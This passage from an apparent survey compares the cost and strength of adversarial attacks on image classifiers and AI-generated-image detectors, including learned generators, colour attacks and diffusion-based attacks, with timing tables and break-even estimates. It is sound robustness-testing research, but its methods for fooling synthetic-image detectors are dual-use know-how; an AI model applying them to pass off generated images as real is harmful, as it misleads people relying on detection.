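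Awad and colleagues timed Tricker against MIG and MuMoDIG, two non-learned attacks designed for transfer. At each step, these attacks average gradients over a path of images leading to the current one, so each step needs many gradients. Both used a bound of 16/255. All experiments ran on an RTX 5000 Ada. The training used batches of eight, but Awad and colleagues do not give the batch size for the timed attacks.

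Tricker took 13.2 milliseconds per image for every detector. The table gives the other times, averaged over the five image sources. Training times were calculated by multiplying the number of epochs by the seconds per epoch.

| Detector | Training Tricker (hours) | MIG, seconds per image | Break-even against MIG | MuMoDIG, seconds per image | Break-even against MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
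| D³ | 2.7 | 15.78 | 608 | 5.55 | 1,730 |
| RINE | 2.8 | 7.79 | 1,296 | 2.16 | 4,693 |
| SPAI | 3.2 | 8.85 | 1,322 | 2.35 | 4,998 |
| GramNet | 0.8 | 0.37 | 7,956 | 0.49 | 5,954 |

Training took just under 2.4 hours on average. For D³, it ran for an average of 32.8 epochs at 292 seconds each, or 9,578 seconds. MIG took 15.78 seconds per image and Tricker 0.0132, a difference of 15.7668 seconds, so Tricker makes up its training time after 608 images (9,578 / 15.7668 = 607.5).

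With a heavier detector, training tends to save time after fewer images. From GramNet to D³, MIG's time per image rises 43-fold, but the training time rises only about 3.4-fold. Nearly all of MIG's computation goes into gradients through the detector. A training step needs only one such gradient per image, and the passes through Tricker itself take the same time whichever detector is the target.

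#### Whether training paid on the study's own test images

Each source has 2,000 test images, a natural comparison for the break-even points. The next table gives the total time to attack them, including the time to train one Tricker.

| Detector | Tricker (minutes) | MIG (minutes) | MuMoDIG (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D³ | 160 | 526 | 185 |
| RINE | 168 | 260 | 72 |
| SPAI | 195 | 295 | 78 |
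| GramNet | 48 | 12 | 16 |

Counting training time, Tricker took less time on D³ than either iterative attack, MIG or MuMoDIG, though it saved only 25 minutes over MuMoDIG. On RINE and SPAI, it was faster than MIG but took more than twice as long as MuMoDIG. On GramNet, it saved no time over either. Over all 20 pairs of detector and source, Tricker took about 48 hours, MIG 91 and MuMoDIG 29.

If one Tricker per detector could handle all five sources, it would attack 10,000 images, which is above every break-even point in the study. Awad and colleagues tested each Tricker on images from the four sources it had not trained on, and in most cases it still fooled the detector on a large share of them. One exception was D³, which still recognised 42.6% of BigGAN images as synthetic when they were attacked by Trickers trained on the other four sources.

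The training source also affects how well a Tricker works on unseen sources. Trickers trained on VQDM images did best, on average over the detectors. A tester who plans to reuse a Tricker would therefore have to check it on a sample from each new source. This takes seconds, while training another can take hours.

#### A cheaper baseline

Awad and colleagues also ran ordinary projected gradient descent, with the same bound as MIG, but did not time it. It fooled D³, GramNet and SPAI on every test image and was less effective only against RINE. It is the natural alternative to Tricker for a white-box test of those three detectors because it needs only one gradient per step.

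Counting gradients gives a rough break-even point for this comparison. Training Tricker on 4,000 images for 32.8 epochs takes 131,200 gradients through D³, as many as a 20-step attack uses on 6,560 images. The corresponding figures are 3,880 images for SPAI and 3,320 for GramNet. If 20 steps are enough and the training and the attack run in batches of similar size, training would not have saved time on 2,000 images for any of the three. The break-even point of 608 for D³ therefore depends heavily on using MIG as the alternative.

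### Speed against strength

All three attacks succeeded almost completely when each could use the detector it was tested on. The detectors recognised 90.4% of unaltered synthetic images on average, but only 0.7% after Tricker, 1.6% after MIG and 0.35% after MuMoDIG. Tricker's images were on average closer to the originals than those of the other two attacks by LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, even though Tricker has no fixed bound on the change to a pixel, which could have given it an unfair advantage.

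Tricker was clearly weaker than MIG and MuMoDIG at fooling detectors other than the one it was trained against. Those detectors still recognised 68.0% of its images on average, compared with 45.8% for MIG and 51.1% for MuMoDIG. Transfer varied widely between detectors. Tricker trained against RINE transferred well to GramNet, which recognised only 6.2% of the images even on unseen sources, but RINE recognised 96.4% when Tricker was trained against GramNet. A tester who trains on GramNet because it is quick would therefore learn very little about RINE.

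Some generators transfer well. On CIFAR-10, the best version of the generator by Phan and colleagues fooled unseen classifiers on about 89% of images, compared with 38% for projected gradient descent. They randomly deleted parts of the perturbation during training so that the generator could not rely on the details of one classifier. Zhu and colleagues averaged gradients over altered copies for a similar reason. Tricker's loss contains nothing intended to help transfer, whereas MIG and MuMoDIG were designed for it, so Tricker's weak transfer may be due more to its loss than to a general limit of generators.

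Ordinary image processing also weakened Tricker more than it weakened the competing attacks. The table shows the share of synthetic images that the detectors recognised after processing. For attacked images, each attack was tested on the detector it had used.

| Attack | JPEG compression, quality 75 (%) | Gaussian blur (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 86.1 |
| Tricker | 32.2 | 59.2 |
| MIG | 0.5 | 25.4 |
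| MuMoDIG | 2.8 | 37.1 |

Part of Tricker's weakness here comes from how Awad and colleagues averaged the results. Its results on processed images include image sources it had not trained on, whereas its 0.7% on unprocessed images covers only cases where the training and test images came from the same source. This doesn't affect MIG and MuMoDIG, which run a new search for each image. The difference is still large enough to matter to someone testing how a detector performs on images from a website that compresses uploads.

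Tricker made almost no difference when images were compressed and tested on a different detector. The detectors recognised 54.8% of its images and 55.1% of unattacked images. GramNet greatly lowers both figures, because compression alone reduces the share it recognises from 93.5% to 0.5%.

The generator of Phan and colleagues remained much more effective after the same level of compression. Classifiers correctly labelled only 1.0% of its ImageNet images before compression and 8.2% afterwards, compared with 4.6% and 12.6% for an iterative gradient attack. The generator was trained to concentrate its changes on the parts of an image that the classifier relies on most, which may have helped. Tricker's loss of strength therefore doesn't rule out using generators on images that will be processed, but it is a reason to test them on processed images.

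### A test outside images

In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to time series, such as sensor readings. Their generator moves each point in the series up or down by the full ε. A second version runs the generator several times with smaller steps. They attacked three kinds of classifier on three small two-class datasets, using an RTX A5000.

On average over the nine combinations, a ten-step gradient attack changed the classifier's answer on 80% of series. The repeated generator reached 74%, the single-pass generator 71%, and one gradient step 48%. The ten-step attack had the highest rate in six combinations. In one of the other three, it did much worse than a single step (11% against 36%), which suggests that its settings were unsuitable there.

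The generators' rates are the best results from several network designs, so a tester would have to train more than one generator to reach them. Baronov and colleagues plotted attack time against strength and found the generators fastest, but did not report the training time. On their largest dataset, Strawberry, the ten-step attack needs 3,700 gradients for all 370 test series. Training a generator on the 613 training series takes 6,130 gradients for ten epochs, and the generators typically needed 10 to 100 epochs to reach full strength. On datasets this small, training a generator therefore takes more computation than it saves.

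They also tried a kind of training that needs less computation. The ten-step attack runs once on every training series, and the generator then learns to imitate the stored changes. Training no longer uses the classifier at that stage, so a large one does not slow down the later epochs. On Strawberry, the best of these generators came close to the attack it had imitated. But the slow ten-step attack must first run on the whole training set, so the break-even point is always higher than the number of training examples, which for Strawberry already exceeds the size of the test set.

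### A head start for a gradient attack

Work done in advance can also speed up an attack that runs a new search for each input. *ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who has to act while data are still arriving, for instance after hearing the beginning of a voice command. Such an attacker needs low latency but may have unlimited time to prepare.

The preparation needs images but no additional network, much like the search for a universal perturbation. For a given true label and target label, the attacker first runs an ordinary attack on m images and keeps the resulting noise patterns P₁ to Pₘ. Each pattern gets the score

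Sᵢ = Σₖ≠ᵢ corr(Pᵢ, Pₖ)

which is high if the pattern resembles the others. The attack on a new image then starts from the pattern with the highest score, not from random noise. Because gradient steps still adapt it to the image, it does not have to work for every image by itself.

For the same level of success, this head start made projected gradient descent up to 12 times as fast and the Carlini and Wagner attack up to five times as fast. Guesmi and colleagues also report a speedup of up to 90 times over earlier methods. Under time limits, the attack succeeded on all handwritten digits at 1,250 images per second, on just over 60% of CIFAR-10 images at 200 per second, and on 60% of ImageNet images at 16 per second.

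The preparation takes little computation for a single pair of labels. If it consists of m ordinary attacks and later attacks are 12 times as fast, it saves time overall after 12m/11 images (about 1.1 times m), ignoring the time needed to compare the patterns. However, each pair of labels needs its own pattern. Ten classes have 90 pairs, and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet have almost a million. The method therefore suits an attacker who wants one specific change of label better than a tester who wants to cover them all.

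### What a timing can establish

Timing a trained generator measures its latency on the hardware used. That is enough for an attacker who needs an immediate result, or for a tester who already has a suitable generator, but it does not show whether the generator saves time once training is included. On GramNet, Tricker was 28 times as fast as MIG, but it would have taken almost 8,000 images to make up for the training time.

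Even a measured break-even point depends on the image quality required. With a low penalty on changes to the image, Tricker trained on RINE and BigGAN images reached a success rate of nearly 99% by the third epoch, but training for RINE ran for 43.8 epochs on average because the images kept looking better. Stopping after three epochs would lower the break-even point against MuMoDIG from 4,693 images to 322, but the images would be worse. Awad and colleagues did not test how well such an early version transfers.

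Batching can instead raise the figure. Without knowing the batch size used in the timed runs, a tester cannot tell how much of the gain from batching is already included in the published times.

A tester can get a more relevant estimate from a short trial that times one epoch of training and a few full batches of the preferred gradient attack. Multiplying the epoch time by a likely number of epochs gives T_train, and the batches give the attack's time per image. One epoch of Tricker's training took between three and ten minutes, depending on the detector. The number of epochs is the most uncertain part of the estimate, since Tricker's average ranged from 17 to 44 across detectors.

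## A timed comparison of attacks that change colours

Many colour attacks start a new search for every image, so they need no training of their own. Zhao and colleagues timed two learned and two non-learned colour attacks on the same processor. The learned attacks were ColorFool and cAdv, the colourisation attack of Bhattad and colleagues. The non-learned attacks were ReColorAdv and AdvCF, Zhao and colleagues' own filter attack.

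### How cAdv and ColorFool use their networks

cAdv keeps the lightness of the original image and has a network colour it again. The network receives the lightness, some of the true colours as hints, and a mask that marks where the hints are. To choose the hints, cAdv groups the image's colours into eight clusters and measures how uncertain the network is about the colours in each. A road is almost always grey, for example, whereas an umbrella can be any colour. Bhattad and colleagues take 50 hints from the clusters with the least uncertainty, which keeps the road grey and leaves the umbrella free to change.

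Each step of the search backpropagates through the classifier and the colourisation network to adjust the hints and the mask. The search ends once the classifier gives the desired wrong label and its confidence has settled. Bhattad and colleagues also tried changing the colourisation network's weights instead of the hints. This version was the easiest to optimise, but it produced unrealistic colours. In one image, a grey road turned blue and the classifier labelled the car on it as a tench, a kind of fish.

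ColorFool shifts colours at random without changing lightness. It uses a segmentation network to find regions of the image, and the permitted shifts depend on the region. People keep their colours, plants can shift only towards green and yellow, and water and sky can shift only towards green and blue. Everything else can take any colour. On trial n of at most N, ColorFool multiplies the shift by n/N, so early trials make small changes. It stops at the first trial that fools the classifier. Because it uses no gradients, it also works on a classifier that returns only labels.

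### How ReColorAdv and AdvCF work without one

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) introduced ReColorAdv in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*. The attack applies a single function to every pixel, so pixels of the same colour all change in the same way. For example, it might turn every red pixel light red. Laidlaw and Feizi argue that people notice such uniform changes less than separate changes to individual pixels, so the attack can make larger changes.

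ReColorAdv stores f as a grid of 16 × 32 × 32 colours and interpolates between the eight nearest grid points for any colour in between. The search minimises

L(f(x)) + λ Σ ‖(f(gⱼ) − gⱼ) − (f(gₖ) − gₖ)‖

over the values of f on the grid. L is low when the classifier is wrong. The sum covers pairs of neighbouring grid points gⱼ and gₖ, and it is small when similar colours move in similar directions. The factor λ sets the weight of this smoothness, and a separate bound limits how far any colour can move. With three values at each of 16,384 grid points, the search adjusts 49,152 numbers.

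AdvCF adjusts far fewer. It imitates the colour curves in photo-editing software, which map each brightness level of a colour channel to a new level. The curve consists of K straight pieces, and piece k has a parameter θₖ that controls its slope. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1 that falls in piece k, the filter gives

F(x) = [θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁ + (Kx − (k − 1)) · θₖ] / (θ₁ + … + θ_K)

The sum of the earlier parameters gives the height at which piece k begins, and the last term in the square brackets gives the rise within the piece. If all the parameters are equal, F(x) = x and the image does not change. For example, if K = 4 and the parameters are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2 : 4, a pixel value of 0.6 falls in the third piece and becomes (1 + 1 + 0.4 × 2) / 8 = 0.35. The pixel becomes darker, but black and white do not change.

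AdvCF starts with every parameter at 1/K. At each step, it filters the original image, runs the classifier, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. It then moves the parameters a fixed distance in the direction that lowers the loss and clips each one to between 1/K and ε/K. ε limits the shape of the curve rather than the change to a pixel. Zhao and colleagues used K = 64 and ε = 16, so one piece can be at most 16 times as steep as another. With a curve for each of the three colour channels, the search adjusts 192 parameters.

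*Adversarial Color Enhancement* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) presented an earlier version of the attack, called ACE. It used the same filter without the clipping and added a penalty to the loss that grew as the parameters moved away from 1/K.

### Times for single images

Zhao and colleagues ran the four colour attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs, using one Tesla P100 processor. They also ran I-FGSM and DDN, two non-learned attacks that change pixels separately. I-FGSM repeats the fast gradient sign step, and DDN limits the overall size of the change rather than the change to each pixel. The attacks were untargeted, with Inception-v3 as the white-box model. ColorFool had up to 500 random trials per image, and the other attacks had 100 gradient steps.

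The attacks change images in such different ways that no common bound exists, so Zhao and colleagues adjusted the attacks' settings until they transferred about equally well to other classifiers. The last column of the table gives the average transfer success on ResNet-50, VGG19 and DenseNet-121.

| Attack | Additional network | Seconds per image | White-box success (%) | Transfer success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
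| I-FGSM | None | 10 | 100.0 | 34.8 |
| DDN | None | 10 | 100.0 | 35.3 |
| AdvCF | None | 12 | 88.7 | 31.9 |
| cAdv | Colourisation | 15 | 93.0 | 31.9 |
| ReColorAdv | None | 15 | 90.0 | 34.7 |
| ColorFool | Segmentation | 40 | 60.2 | 32.7 |

At these speeds, processing all 1,000 images takes less than three hours with either pixel attack, just over four with cAdv or ReColorAdv, and about eleven with ColorFool.

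The matching worked well on the three models in the last column but not on AlexNet, an older and simpler classifier, where the colour attacks succeeded on 57% to 70% of images and the pixel attacks on only 26% to 30%. Matching the attacks by transfer also meant that they did not run at their usual settings. ReColorAdv ran with three times its usual colour bound and for only 100 steps, whereas Laidlaw and Feizi used 300 in their main tests. On an unhardened CIFAR-10 classifier, however, going from 100 to 300 steps reduced accuracy only from 4.4% to 3.0%.

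ColorFool can probably achieve a higher white-box success rate than 60.2%. In *Natural Color Fool*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran it with its default settings on the same model and the same kind of image set, and measured 84.1%. Their figure includes images that the model misclassified before the attack, but these were about 19% of the set, too few to explain the whole difference.

### Why ColorFool was slow and cAdv was not

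ColorFool, the slowest attack in the table, is a learned attack, but its segmentation network accounts for little of the running time. Even if the network's single run took a full second, the random trials would take the other 39 seconds. ColorFool failed on about 40% of the images and must have used all 500 trials on each of them, so it averaged at least 200 trials per image over the whole set.

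Random search is also slow without a network. An older non-learned attack by Hosseini and Poovendran shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image at random, and Shamsabadi and colleagues allowed it up to 1,000 trials. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of AdvCF that picked its filter parameters at random. It was much less successful than the gradient version under the same bound, even with ten times as many tries. Giving the curve more pieces helped the gradient search but made the random search harder, because there were more parameters to guess.

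cAdv does run its network at every step, forward and backward, yet it took no longer than ReColorAdv. Both needed about five seconds more than the pixel attacks, or 50 milliseconds per step. In cAdv, most of this probably goes to the colourisation network, and in ReColorAdv to interpolating the colour of every pixel and computing the smoothness term. A non-learned attack can therefore lose as much time to a complicated colour mapping as a learned attack loses to a network.

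The tie may slightly overstate cAdv's speed relative to ReColorAdv's. cAdv produces images of 224 by 224 pixels, while the test photographs measured 299 by 299, which is 78% more pixels. If ReColorAdv worked at the full size, it had more to process at each step.

The small differences in the table are less reliable. Reducing the AdvCF curve from 64 pieces to eight cut its time by 25%, to about nine seconds, which is less than the pixel attacks take. But a filter can only add work to a gradient step, so a difference of a second or two between attacks may come from the code more than the method.

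#### A later comparison of two filter attacks

Two later attacks show the same effect of the number of steps. *ALA* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar 64-piece curve to lightness and left the colours unchanged. The curve does not have to rise everywhere, so an area that was lighter than its surroundings can become darker. With this freedom and a random starting curve, ALA fooled ResNet-50 on 97.5% of images, compared with 84.3% for the basic version.

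Huang and colleagues compared ALA with FilterFool, a learned attack from *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020). FilterFool trains a small convolutional network to imitate an ordinary image filter, such as one that sharpens details, while also fooling the classifier. It trains a separate network for each image, so it needs no training set. ALA took about five hours and FilterFool took more than 100.

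The number of operations explains this gap. Each FilterFool iteration takes 10.96 billion operations and each ALA iteration 8.24 billion, so the network adds only about a third. FilterFool also ran 1,500 iterations per image, while ALA ran 100. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 20, which matches the ratio of 100 hours to five. The extra time had some benefit, since FilterFool succeeded on every image and its results on ResNet-50 were slightly closer to the originals than ALA's by LPIPS (0.111 against 0.124).

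### What batching does to the ranking

Zhao and colleagues also ran AdvCF in 40 batches of 25 images, which cut its time from 12 seconds to about one second per image, and from three hours and twenty minutes to about 17 minutes for the whole set. They report no batched times for the other five attacks, so AdvCF's one second and cAdv's 15 seconds don't show that AdvCF is 15 times as fast.

Batching would almost certainly speed up the pixel attacks as well. I-FGSM took 10 seconds for 100 steps, or 100 milliseconds per gradient. Niu and colleagues ran a similar attack on the same classifier in batches of 64 and needed about 2 milliseconds per gradient, though not necessarily on comparable hardware. Most of the 10 seconds was therefore probably overhead and idle capacity, which batching reduces. ReColorAdv can also run in batches, since Laidlaw and Feizi ran it while training CIFAR-10 classifiers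 with a batch size of 500.

The gain from batching is harder to predict for cAdv. With single images, its second network can use some of the processor's idle capacity, adding little time. In a full batch, that network and the classifier need the same processor capacity and memory. If batching made AdvCF twelve times as fast but cAdv only four times, for example, cAdv would take almost four seconds per image, nearly four times as long as AdvCF instead of 25% longer. The published times are not enough to tell whether this would happen.

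Unlike the steps of a gradient attack, ColorFool's trials do not depend on each other, so a program could test 25 colour shifts of the same photograph at once and keep the smallest that works. A twelvefold speed-up would cut the time for one image from 40 seconds to about three, less than any gradient attack in the table needs. The order of the attacks by latency may therefore depend on how well they are programmed.

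ACE is the only other attack in this family with a batched time available. Zhao and colleagues measured about two seconds per image, again with batches of 25 on a P100, and allowed up to 500 iterations with early stopping. They argued that cAdv's deep colourisation network adds computational overhead because it has a huge number of parameters. On single images, the times for cAdv and AdvCF differed by three seconds.

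### The data behind the borrowed networks

cAdv uses a colourisation network from Richard Zhang and colleagues. According to Bhattad and colleagues, it produces natural colours on ImageNet photographs, and Zhao and colleagues describe its pretraining data as massive. Such a network can learn from ordinary colour photographs without human labels, because each photograph already contains the correct colours. Shamsabadi and colleagues used a segmentation network that distinguishes 150 types of region. It was trained on ADE20K, where every image comes with a map of its regions. These maps are much harder to collect than colour photographs. Neither group states how many images its network was trained on.

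ReColorAdv and AdvCF need no images beyond the one under attack. However, Laidlaw and Feizi chose a colour space, the grid size and the bounds by hand, and these choices serve some of the same purposes as cAdv's network. For example, a finer grid for lightness sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

#### The fixed image size

The colourisation network that cAdv borrows also accepts only images of 224 by 224 pixels, so Zhao and colleagues left cAdv out of their experiment on hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers, which use 32 by 32 images. A tester could enlarge the images, but the network would then process 49 times as many pixels. The other three colour attacks do not require a particular image size.

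The experiment shows what a tester can miss by leaving out colour attacks. The table gives the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, one of them unhardened, on unaltered images and under each attack.

| Classifier | Unaltered (%) | I-FGSM (%) | AdvCF (%) | ColorFool (%) | ReColorAdv (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hardened | 95.6 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 0.2 |
| Hardened against I-FGSM | 86.7 | 49.6 | 16.5 | 0.7 | 20.1 |
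| Hardened against AdvCF | 87.2 | 5.5 | 54.0 | 42.4 | 8.5 |

The classifier hardened against pixel changes was right on half of the I-FGSM images but almost none of the ColorFool images. The one hardened against AdvCF also withstood ColorFool fairly well, but not ReColorAdv. No single colour attack can therefore represent the others, and it is unknown how cAdv would have done on these classifiers.

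Training a classifier to resist attacks requires running many more attacks than testing it does, so the time per image matters even more. Zhao and colleagues trained on 50,000 images for 30 epochs and ran 50 AdvCF steps on each image. If they attacked every image in every epoch, the attacks alone required 75 million gradient computations.

### What people thought of the images

The additional network in learned attacks might be worthwhile if it made the altered images look better. Zhao and colleagues tested this by showing 262 crowd workers an original photograph with two attacked versions below it and asking which version would be more acceptable to share on social media. The study used 222 photographs on which all four colour attacks had fooled at least one model other than Inception-v3.

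| Comparison | Preferred attack | Share of choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| cAdv and ColorFool | cAdv | 74.0 |
| ReColorAdv and ColorFool | ReColorAdv | 69.7 |
| cAdv and AdvCF | cAdv | 68.0 |
| ReColorAdv and AdvCF | ReColorAdv | 67.1 |
| AdvCF and ColorFool | AdvCF | 60.1 |
| cAdv and ReColorAdv | cAdv | 55.7 |

Workers preferred cAdv to AdvCF by about two to one, a clear benefit for three more seconds per image. But ReColorAdv did almost as well against AdvCF, took the same time as cAdv and needed no pretraining, so the colourisation network gave cAdv only a small advantage over the better non-learned attack. ColorFool came last even though it also uses a network. Its segmentation sometimes divided objects wrongly, and it gave unrealistic colours to things outside its four protected categories.

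Zhao and colleagues think ReColorAdv did well because it changes lightness more than colour, so its images look like faded photographs. People are less sensitive to such changes. They preferred AdvCF to cAdv when AdvCF's colours happened to suit the objects, but AdvCF applies the same curve to the whole image, so it cannot avoid making a sky or face look unnatural. cAdv is better in those cases because its changes are more local.

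The settings may have put cAdv at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues took its colour hints from two clusters to match the other attacks' transfer success, but Bhattad and colleagues recommend four. When Bhattad and colleagues asked people to pick the realistic image from an original and an altered one, they picked the cAdv image 43.7% of the time with two clusters and 47.3% with four, where 50% would mean they could not tell the images apart. ReColorAdv also ran at an unusually high strength, so it is hard to say whether it or cAdv would look better at normal settings.

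Natural Color Fool, by Yuan and colleagues, uses pretraining differently and improved transfer more clearly. It combines a segmentation network with a library of realistic colour schemes from ADE20K. The attack tries 50 random schemes, refines the best one with 15 gradient steps, and repeats this ten times. That takes 650 forward and 150 backward passes through the surrogate, about four times the computation of AdvCF's 100 steps. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, 72.1% of Natural Color Fool's images fooled VGG19, compared with 40.8% for cAdv and 39.9% for ReColorAdv.

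Without the library, the attack's success rate on ResNet-18 fell from 57.7% to 24.6% when Inception-v3 was the surrogate. Part of the library's benefit comes from allowing larger colour changes. Hosseini and Poovendran's random hue shifts, which use no data, fooled VGG19 on 46.9% of images, more than cAdv did, but the resulting colours often look unnatural. The library lets the attack make large changes while keeping the colours realistic.

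Automatic image-quality scores cost less than a user study, but they do not agree well with people's judgments. Yuan and colleagues used NIMA, a network that predicts how people rate photographs. It rated ColorFool's images above those of cAdv and ReColorAdv on both technical quality and aesthetics. Crowd workers had the opposite preference, though the attacks ran at different settings. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation, covers cAdv and Natural Color Fool as well as attacks that use diffusion models, a later way of making natural-looking changes with an existing network.

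## Timings of attacks that use diffusion models

An attack that uses a diffusion model may have to run the model several times in each step of its search, whereas cAdv runs its colourisation network only once per step. But a diffusion attack can change textures and shapes as well as colours.

### How an attack uses a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, software mixes an image z₀ with random noise n,

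zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · n

and the network learns to predict n from the mixture. The number aₜ falls as t rises, so later mixtures contain less of the image. To make a new image, the model starts from noise, predicts the noise it contains, removes part of it and repeats. Stable Diffusion does this with latents, and a decoder turns the last latent into pixels.

Most of these attacks, like the one by Chen and colleagues, begin with inversion, which runs the denoising steps backwards to get a latent for the photograph. They then change this latent or the denoising steps to fool a classifier.

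| Stage | Work for one photograph | Time and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | One run of the encoder | Little of either |
| Inversion | The denoising network runs once per step | Moderate time, little memory |
| Correction | Some attacks adjust the model or its prompt until it rebuilds the photograph accurately | Often many gradient steps |
| Search | Each trial runs the remaining denoising steps, the decoder and the surrogate, usually followed by a backward pass | Usually most of the time, and memory that grows with the number of denoising steps |
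| Final decoding | One run of the decoder | Little of either |

Many attacks also give the model a label for what the photograph shows. This doubles the number of times the denoising network runs, because at each step the model predicts the noise once with the label and once without it, then amplifies the difference.

### Timings on the same processors

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* compares its own attack, Latent-ZOsignSGD, with several others on an L40 and a newer Blackwell processor. DiffAttack, the attack by Chen and colleagues, changes the latent partway through the denoising steps, while ACA changes it at the start. APA first fine-tunes the diffusion model on the photograph. NatADiff makes a new image instead of editing a photograph, using a prompt that names both the true class and a wrong one. PI-FGSM and S²I-FGSM are non-learned gradient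 attacks designed for transfer.

The times are for attacks that use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, except Latent-ZOsignSGD, which has it as the target. They exclude pretraining and model loading but include preparation for each image, such as ACA's inversion and APA's fine-tuning. The accuracy column gives the average over eleven target models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. FID measures how far the statistics of a set of images are from those of a reference set, so lower is better.

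| Attack | Seconds per image, L40 | Seconds per image, Blackwell | Accuracy after the attack (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 89.4 | 57.8 |
| PI-FGSM | 0.09 | 0.04 | 44.3 | 94.0 |
| S²I-FGSM | 1.2 | 0.8 | 41.9 | 77.2 |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD, up to 360 queries | 10.3 | 6.5 | 21.3 | 59.4 |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD, up to 720 queries | 12.2 | 7.6 | 12.1 | 59.6 |
| DiffAttack | 18.3 | 10.9 | 39.4 | 65.4 |
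| APA-GC | 82.9 | 46.6 | 17.7 | 72.0 |
| APA-SG | 87.3 | 47.8 | 28.0 | 65.2 |
| NatADiff | 90.3 | 41.4 | 34.3 | 66.1 |
| ACA | 115.3 | 63.2 | 38.6 | 64.8 |

On the L40, attacking 1,000 photographs took a minute and a half with PI-FGSM, five hours with DiffAttack and 32 hours with ACA. Only the two attacks that don't use a diffusion model were faster than Latent-ZOsignSGD, and they had the worst FID.

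The attacks were not equally successful, so the table does not show how long each needs to reach a given strength. DiffAttack took about 200 times as long as PI-FGSM but lowered accuracy by only five more percentage points. ACA took almost 100 times as long as S²I-FGSM and lowered accuracy by three more points. Among the transfer attacks, the longer running time is easiest to justify for APA-GC, which took about 70 times as long as S²I-FGSM but left accuracy 24 points lower.

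Unlike the transfer attacks, Latent-ZOsignSGD has the advantage of using the target's output probabilities, but it has to run again for every target. A tester can try one set of transfer images on any number of models. At these speeds, running Latent-ZOsignSGD with up to 360 queries per target takes longer than a single run of DiffAttack when there are two targets, APA-GC when there are nine, and ACA when there are twelve.

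### Why the query attack took less time

Latent-ZOsignSGD estimates a gradient without a backward pass. It moves the latent z slightly in q random directions u₁ to u_q and observes how the target's output changes:

ĝ = (1/q) Σₖ [(S(z + ηuₖ) − S(z)) / η] · uₖ

S is the logarithm of the probability that the target gives to a wrong label, usually its second choice, and η is the size of the trial move. The attack then changes every number in the latent by a fixed amount, in the direction given by the sign of ĝ.

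The attack makes up to 60 queries before the first of five denoising steps and up to 60 more after each step, for a maximum of 360. Each query decodes the current latent and classifies the result, without running the remaining denoising steps. A variant used all its queries on the starting latent and ran the denoising steps for every query. On the Blackwell processor, the variant took 39.8 seconds per image, compared with 6.4 for the original attack. It was also weaker, leaving ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 34.5% instead of 21.8%, although its FID was about one point better.

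The number of queries is a poor guide to running time. Doubling the maximum number of queries from 360 to 720 added only two seconds on the L40, partly because each round stops once the image fools the target. Another version kept the original 360 queries and used up to 305 more to search for a better prompt, which added 12 seconds because testing a prompt requires new noise predictions. The prompt search lowered average accuracy to 15.4%, a smaller improvement than doubling the maximum gave. Latent-HSJA, an attack that receives only the target's predicted label, ran the remaining denoising steps for every candidate and took 51 seconds for 360 queries.

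### Fine-tuning the model for each image

Even small changes to a latent can make the model produce a noticeably different picture. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced APA to reduce this problem. APA fine-tunes a small set of added weights until the model predicts the noise in noisy versions of the photograph more accurately. The model then tends to return to that photograph even after the attack has changed the latent.

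APA fine-tunes the model again for every photograph, so there is no break-even point. The timing table gives only a total for each version of APA, so it doesn't show how much of the 80 to 90 seconds is spent on fine-tuning.

After fine-tuning, APA makes ten updates to the latent. Its two versions differ in how they obtain the gradient:

- APA-SG skips the denoising steps in the backward pass. It takes the gradient at the end of the chain, multiplies it by a constant and uses the result as an approximation of the gradient at the start. This saves memory, so it can use all 50 steps.
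- APA-GC computes the gradient through the whole chain. It stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the others, which saves memory but takes more time, so Jiang and colleagues shortened the chain to ten steps.

APA-SG and APA-GC took almost the same time, but APA-GC was much stronger. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, APA-GC fooled nine other models on an average of 88.0% of images, compared with 75.3% for APA-SG and 59.5% for ACA. Making the chain longer than ten steps weakened APA-GC, so stopping at ten saved time without weakening the attack.

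The high transfer rates depend on two additions to the fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues averaged gradients over images from different denoising steps and added guidance from the surrogate at each step. Without these additions, APA-SG fooled the other models on 48.3% of images, fewer than ACA. The fine-tuning mainly keeps the result close to the original. APA-SG scored 0.25 on LPIPS, where lower means more similar, and ACA scored 0.37.

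Another version of APA changes the encoded prompt instead of the latent. It fooled the other models on 62.1% of images, slightly more than ACA, with an LPIPS of only 0.09. A tester who needs images close to the originals might prefer this version to APA-GC, even though it has a lower success rate.

### Attacking during fewer denoising steps

*TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of denoising steps at which an attack acts. It changes the noisy image at only 3 to 20 steps, around the point where the image begins to form a recognisable picture. It computes gradients through the surrogate classifier but not through the diffusion model, so it avoids storing the results of a long chain of denoising steps.

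The saving applies mainly to the attack steps, because the denoising network in the published algorithm still runs at every step, including those where TAIGen changes nothing. On ImageNet, TAIGen acts on 20 of the 100 steps.

TAIGen took 12 seconds per image on a V100 processor, or 6.6 seconds with early stopping. Roy and colleagues describe it as ten times as fast as existing diffusion attacks, but the only time they compare it with is 125.33 seconds for ACA, which they copied from ACA's own paper. ACA is also a slow attack. DiffAttack took 18.3 seconds in the L40 timings, so TAIGen's advantage over it could be small, although TAIGen would probably run faster on an L40 than on the older V100.

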